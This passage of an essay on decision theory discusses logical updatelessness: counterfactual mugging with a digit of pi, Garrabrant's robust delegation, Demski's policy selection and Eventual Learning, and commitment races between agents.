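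The digit also makes it harder to say what Omega is predicting. With a coin, Omega can simulate telling the traveler that it landed tails and see whether she pays. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what she would do if it were even. But a traveler who checks the digit will find it is odd, so a faithful simulation never reaches the situation Omega is asking about.

Nesov's solution is for Omega to edit the agent's program. Wherever the program computes whether the digit is odd, Omega puts in the opposite answer and then runs the rest. A reader objects that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true, so the result depends on how Omega happens to edit the program. The same reader asks what Omega would do if the question were whether zero is odd. Nesov answers that an agent's knowledge of one remote digit comes from a single calculation,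 which Omega can replace, whereas its knowledge that zero is even affects its thinking everywhere. He thinks the edit is harder for zero but still meaningful.

Another reader suggests that the agent is really uncertain about its own program. If Omega tests edited copies, an agent that computes an even digit can't tell whether it is the original or a copy whose answer Omega has changed. It might therefore pay without supposing that pi could have been different. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related idea in a formal theory of agents that are part of the world they predict. Such an agent is uncertain which program it is running, and it predicts the results of an action by conditioning on having taken it. This lets it take account of similar agents without relying on suppositions about false mathematics, which the paper calls "yet-to-be-formalized". But uncertainty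 about its program gives an agent a reason to pay Omega only as long as it can't rule out being a copy, whereas the AI with a successor had a reason that didn't depend on this.

### Trusting a later self that knows more

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) explains why updateless choice is much harder with digits than with coins. The models that define updatelessness assume an agent that has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs and learns only by observing. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows exactly how each possible game works. Such an agent is as powerful at the start as it will ever be, so it can choose a policy that covers everything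 it might observe, and its later selves can follow that policy without thinking.

An early self that hasn't done the mathematics can't write such a policy. If its later self will learn the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, a complete policy needs an entry for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, more than 10³⁰. Even if the early self could store all the entries, it couldn't work out what most of them should be. It has to choose a program that it doesn't fully understand and that will do more computation than it can.

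Garrabrant therefore counts this as a problem of robust delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful agent to act on its behalf. His usual example is a person who builds an AI. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other one, but it may not stay that way. To avoid conflict between the early and late selves, something simple enough for the early self to follow has to govern both, and the late self has to use its greater abilities to serve it.

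Garrabrant's early agent leaves computation to its later self but wants to keep control over what the later self does with the results. This is almost the opposite of the earlier meaning of "delegation", in which the traveler on Thursday leaves deliberation to her earlier self.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski proposes a way to do this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). He uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on which statements are true. The agent then acts in three steps:

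1. It runs the inductor briefly, which gives it rough beliefs.
2. It uses these beliefs to choose the policy with the highest expected value. A policy is a program that takes the beliefs of a longer-running inductor and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for longer and lets the chosen policy turn the better beliefs into an action.

One possible policy is to take whatever action the later beliefs favor, which leaves the later self unconstrained. Another is to pay Omega regardless of the later beliefs. The earlier self doesn't need a separate instruction for everything the later self might learn. In *Predictable Exploration*, another post from 2017, Demski suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies about just a few key beliefs.

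Suppose the early stage lasts a minute, the later stage lasts an hour, and computing the digit takes ten minutes. The early stage thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it chooses to pay. The later stage finds that the digit is even and pays anyway. If computing the digit takes only half a minute, the early stage knows the digit is even. Paying would then only lose $100, so the agent refuses.

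The early stage can be fairly well informed and still choose to pay. If *q* is its probability that the digit is even, paying is the better policy when

$10,000(1 − *q*) > $100*q*,

which holds whenever *q* is below about 0.99. At 95% confidence that the digit is even, for instance, paying is still worth $405 on average.

Choosing early can also be useful when the other party has less computing power than the agent. Suppose an open box holds $1,000 and a sealed box may hold $1 million. A predictor has filled the sealed box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. The agent can compute for longer than the predictor, so it can work out exactly what the predictor did. If it does this before choosing, it will take both boxes whatever it finds, because the $1,000 is extra either way. A predictor that can foresee this will leave the sealed box empty, and the agent will get $1,000. An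 agent that selects its policy early can decide to leave the $1,000. The predictor has time to reproduce this short computation, so it fills the sealed box and the agent gets $1 million.

### How early is early enough?

Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the designer stops the early stage at the right moment, after it has formed sensible beliefs but before it learns the fact that the policy is supposed to ignore. Stopping earlier would make the agent pay even when the digit is easier to compute, but the agent would then choose all its policies on worse beliefs. The method doesn't specify where to stop, and Demski's results apply only in the long run, as the available computing time grows.

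A reader asks why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto answers that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also let the agent make sillier choices at the start. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because taking in too little information leaves the agent's beliefs too rough and taking in too much spoils the bargain with Omega. To know exactly which information to take in, the agent would have to think about all of it first or be lucky with its starting beliefs.

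People making agreements can face a similar choice. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), by Wei Dai, considers parties with different aims who will have an AI act for them. They could agree now on how much weight to give each party's aims, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant mathematical facts. Or they could let the AI work out the weights later, when it knows more. Dai also asks whether they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

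Demski points out two further weaknesses in his method. Once the early stage has chosen a policy, the agent has to follow it and can't go on considering whether another would be better. He also believes the method fails a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment. He sketches a proof, which he hadn't checked in detail, that the agent will eventually refuse to cross except as an experiment, however slowly its early stage grows. One reader doubts the proof.

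### When the early self is wrong

The calculation that favors paying Omega assumes that the early self has the right odds. Demski questions this assumption in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024; UDT is updateless decision theory). He imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Judged from before the toss, each payment has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 and received nothing. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent keeps paying because of an outcome it has long known to be impossible.

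An agent's early beliefs can also include strange possibilities that later control what it does. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to live on Earth, where it will meet Omega, or in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5*R*, where *R* is the lizards' reward. The agent will therefore refuse Omega whenever *R* is more than $4,950, even after it learns that it lives on Earth and no lizards will reward it.

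Under Demski's suggested remedy, Eventual Learning, the agent always follows the policy that was best given what it knew at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps advancing. Suppose it always lags ten weeks behind. If Omega keeps asking for money because of the same toss, the agent pays for ten weeks and then stops, because by the eleventh week the knowledge it relies on includes the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because no result is ten weeks old when Omega asks. The agent can still profit from bargains of this kind, but it doesn't keep paying forever because of one old mistake or piece of bad luck.

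In an imaginary dialogue, Demski raises the obvious objection that the early self would want to remove the remedy. The agent believes it loses money when it stops paying, so it has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that never stops. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision theory either. An agent may also reasonably expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing in detail what they will be. A perfect early self could allow for this by planning a response to every set of beliefs it might come to have. A limited early self can't consider them all, so it may do better to let the later beliefs replace its own.

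Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. Eventual Learning also doesn't specify how long the lag should be, so the question of how early to choose remains, now as a question about the length of the lag.

Soto is more worried about what happens when several agents choose early. Suppose two agents can share $10 if their demands total no more than that. An agent that has already committed to demanding $8 may get it, because the other agent will work out that $2 is better than nothing. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and before thinking much. If both commit to $8, they get nothing. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. Soto expects that agents with different starting beliefs would often choose incompatible policies, and that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments.

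One of Soto's readers would treat observations and computations differently. Such an agent pays Omega when the bargain depends on a coin, but refuses when it depends on a digit the agent can compute. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The reader accepts that the agent will miss some profitable bargains, but doubts that bargains about digits are common. Soto answers that the line between observations and computations isn't sharp, and that other agents may still exploit those that respect it. The agent would also lose in the case of the two boxes, since it finds out what the predictor did by computing. Even so, this policy may be a sensible compromise for an agent that has more to fear from bad early beliefs than from missing a rare bargain.

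None of these proposals has settled the matter. Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he isn't sure the theory is on the right track. He lists commitment races among its open problems and says it isn't clear how to get the most obvious form of logical updatelessness to work.

### The two kinds of delegation

The traveler who relies on Monday's decision and an agent that relies on an early policy can both seem to be sticking to a plan, but the two cases differ in almost every other way.

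| | The traveler's decision on Monday | A policy chosen before computing the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Who has done the relevant computing? | The earlier self | The later self |
| What does the agent save or gain? | Time and effort on Thursday | Rewards from others who respond to its policy |
| Does the later self save thought? | Yes | Not necessarily, since it may compute the digit and pay anyway |
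| What can go wrong? | The decision is out of date, or rests on an unnoticed mistake | The policy rests on poor early beliefs, and the agent can't get out of it |
| What should make the agent think again? | Signs of trouble, or better conditions for deliberating | Nothing, for a strictly updateless agent, or the passage of time under Eventual Learning |

Ferrero's account can't justify the early policy, because it requires that conditions for deliberating have not improved, and in this case they improve by design. The agent that has computed the digit doesn't need an earlier decision to stand in for its own judgment, since it now has the better answer. If it should pay at all, the reason must be that paying is part of a policy that was valuable by the early self's standards.

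That reason applies only when something depends on what the agent would do in circumstances other than its own. Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do after tails, and the predictor fills the box because of the policy it foresees. The trains run the same way regardless of the traveler's policy. If she resolved, before looking at a timetable, to take the 6:00 train whatever the timetable showed, she would gain nothing by keeping that resolution after finding that no such train existed or that a better one left at 6:10. If nobody is predicting her or relying on her, the best policy, even judged before she looks, is to check the timetable and use what she learns.
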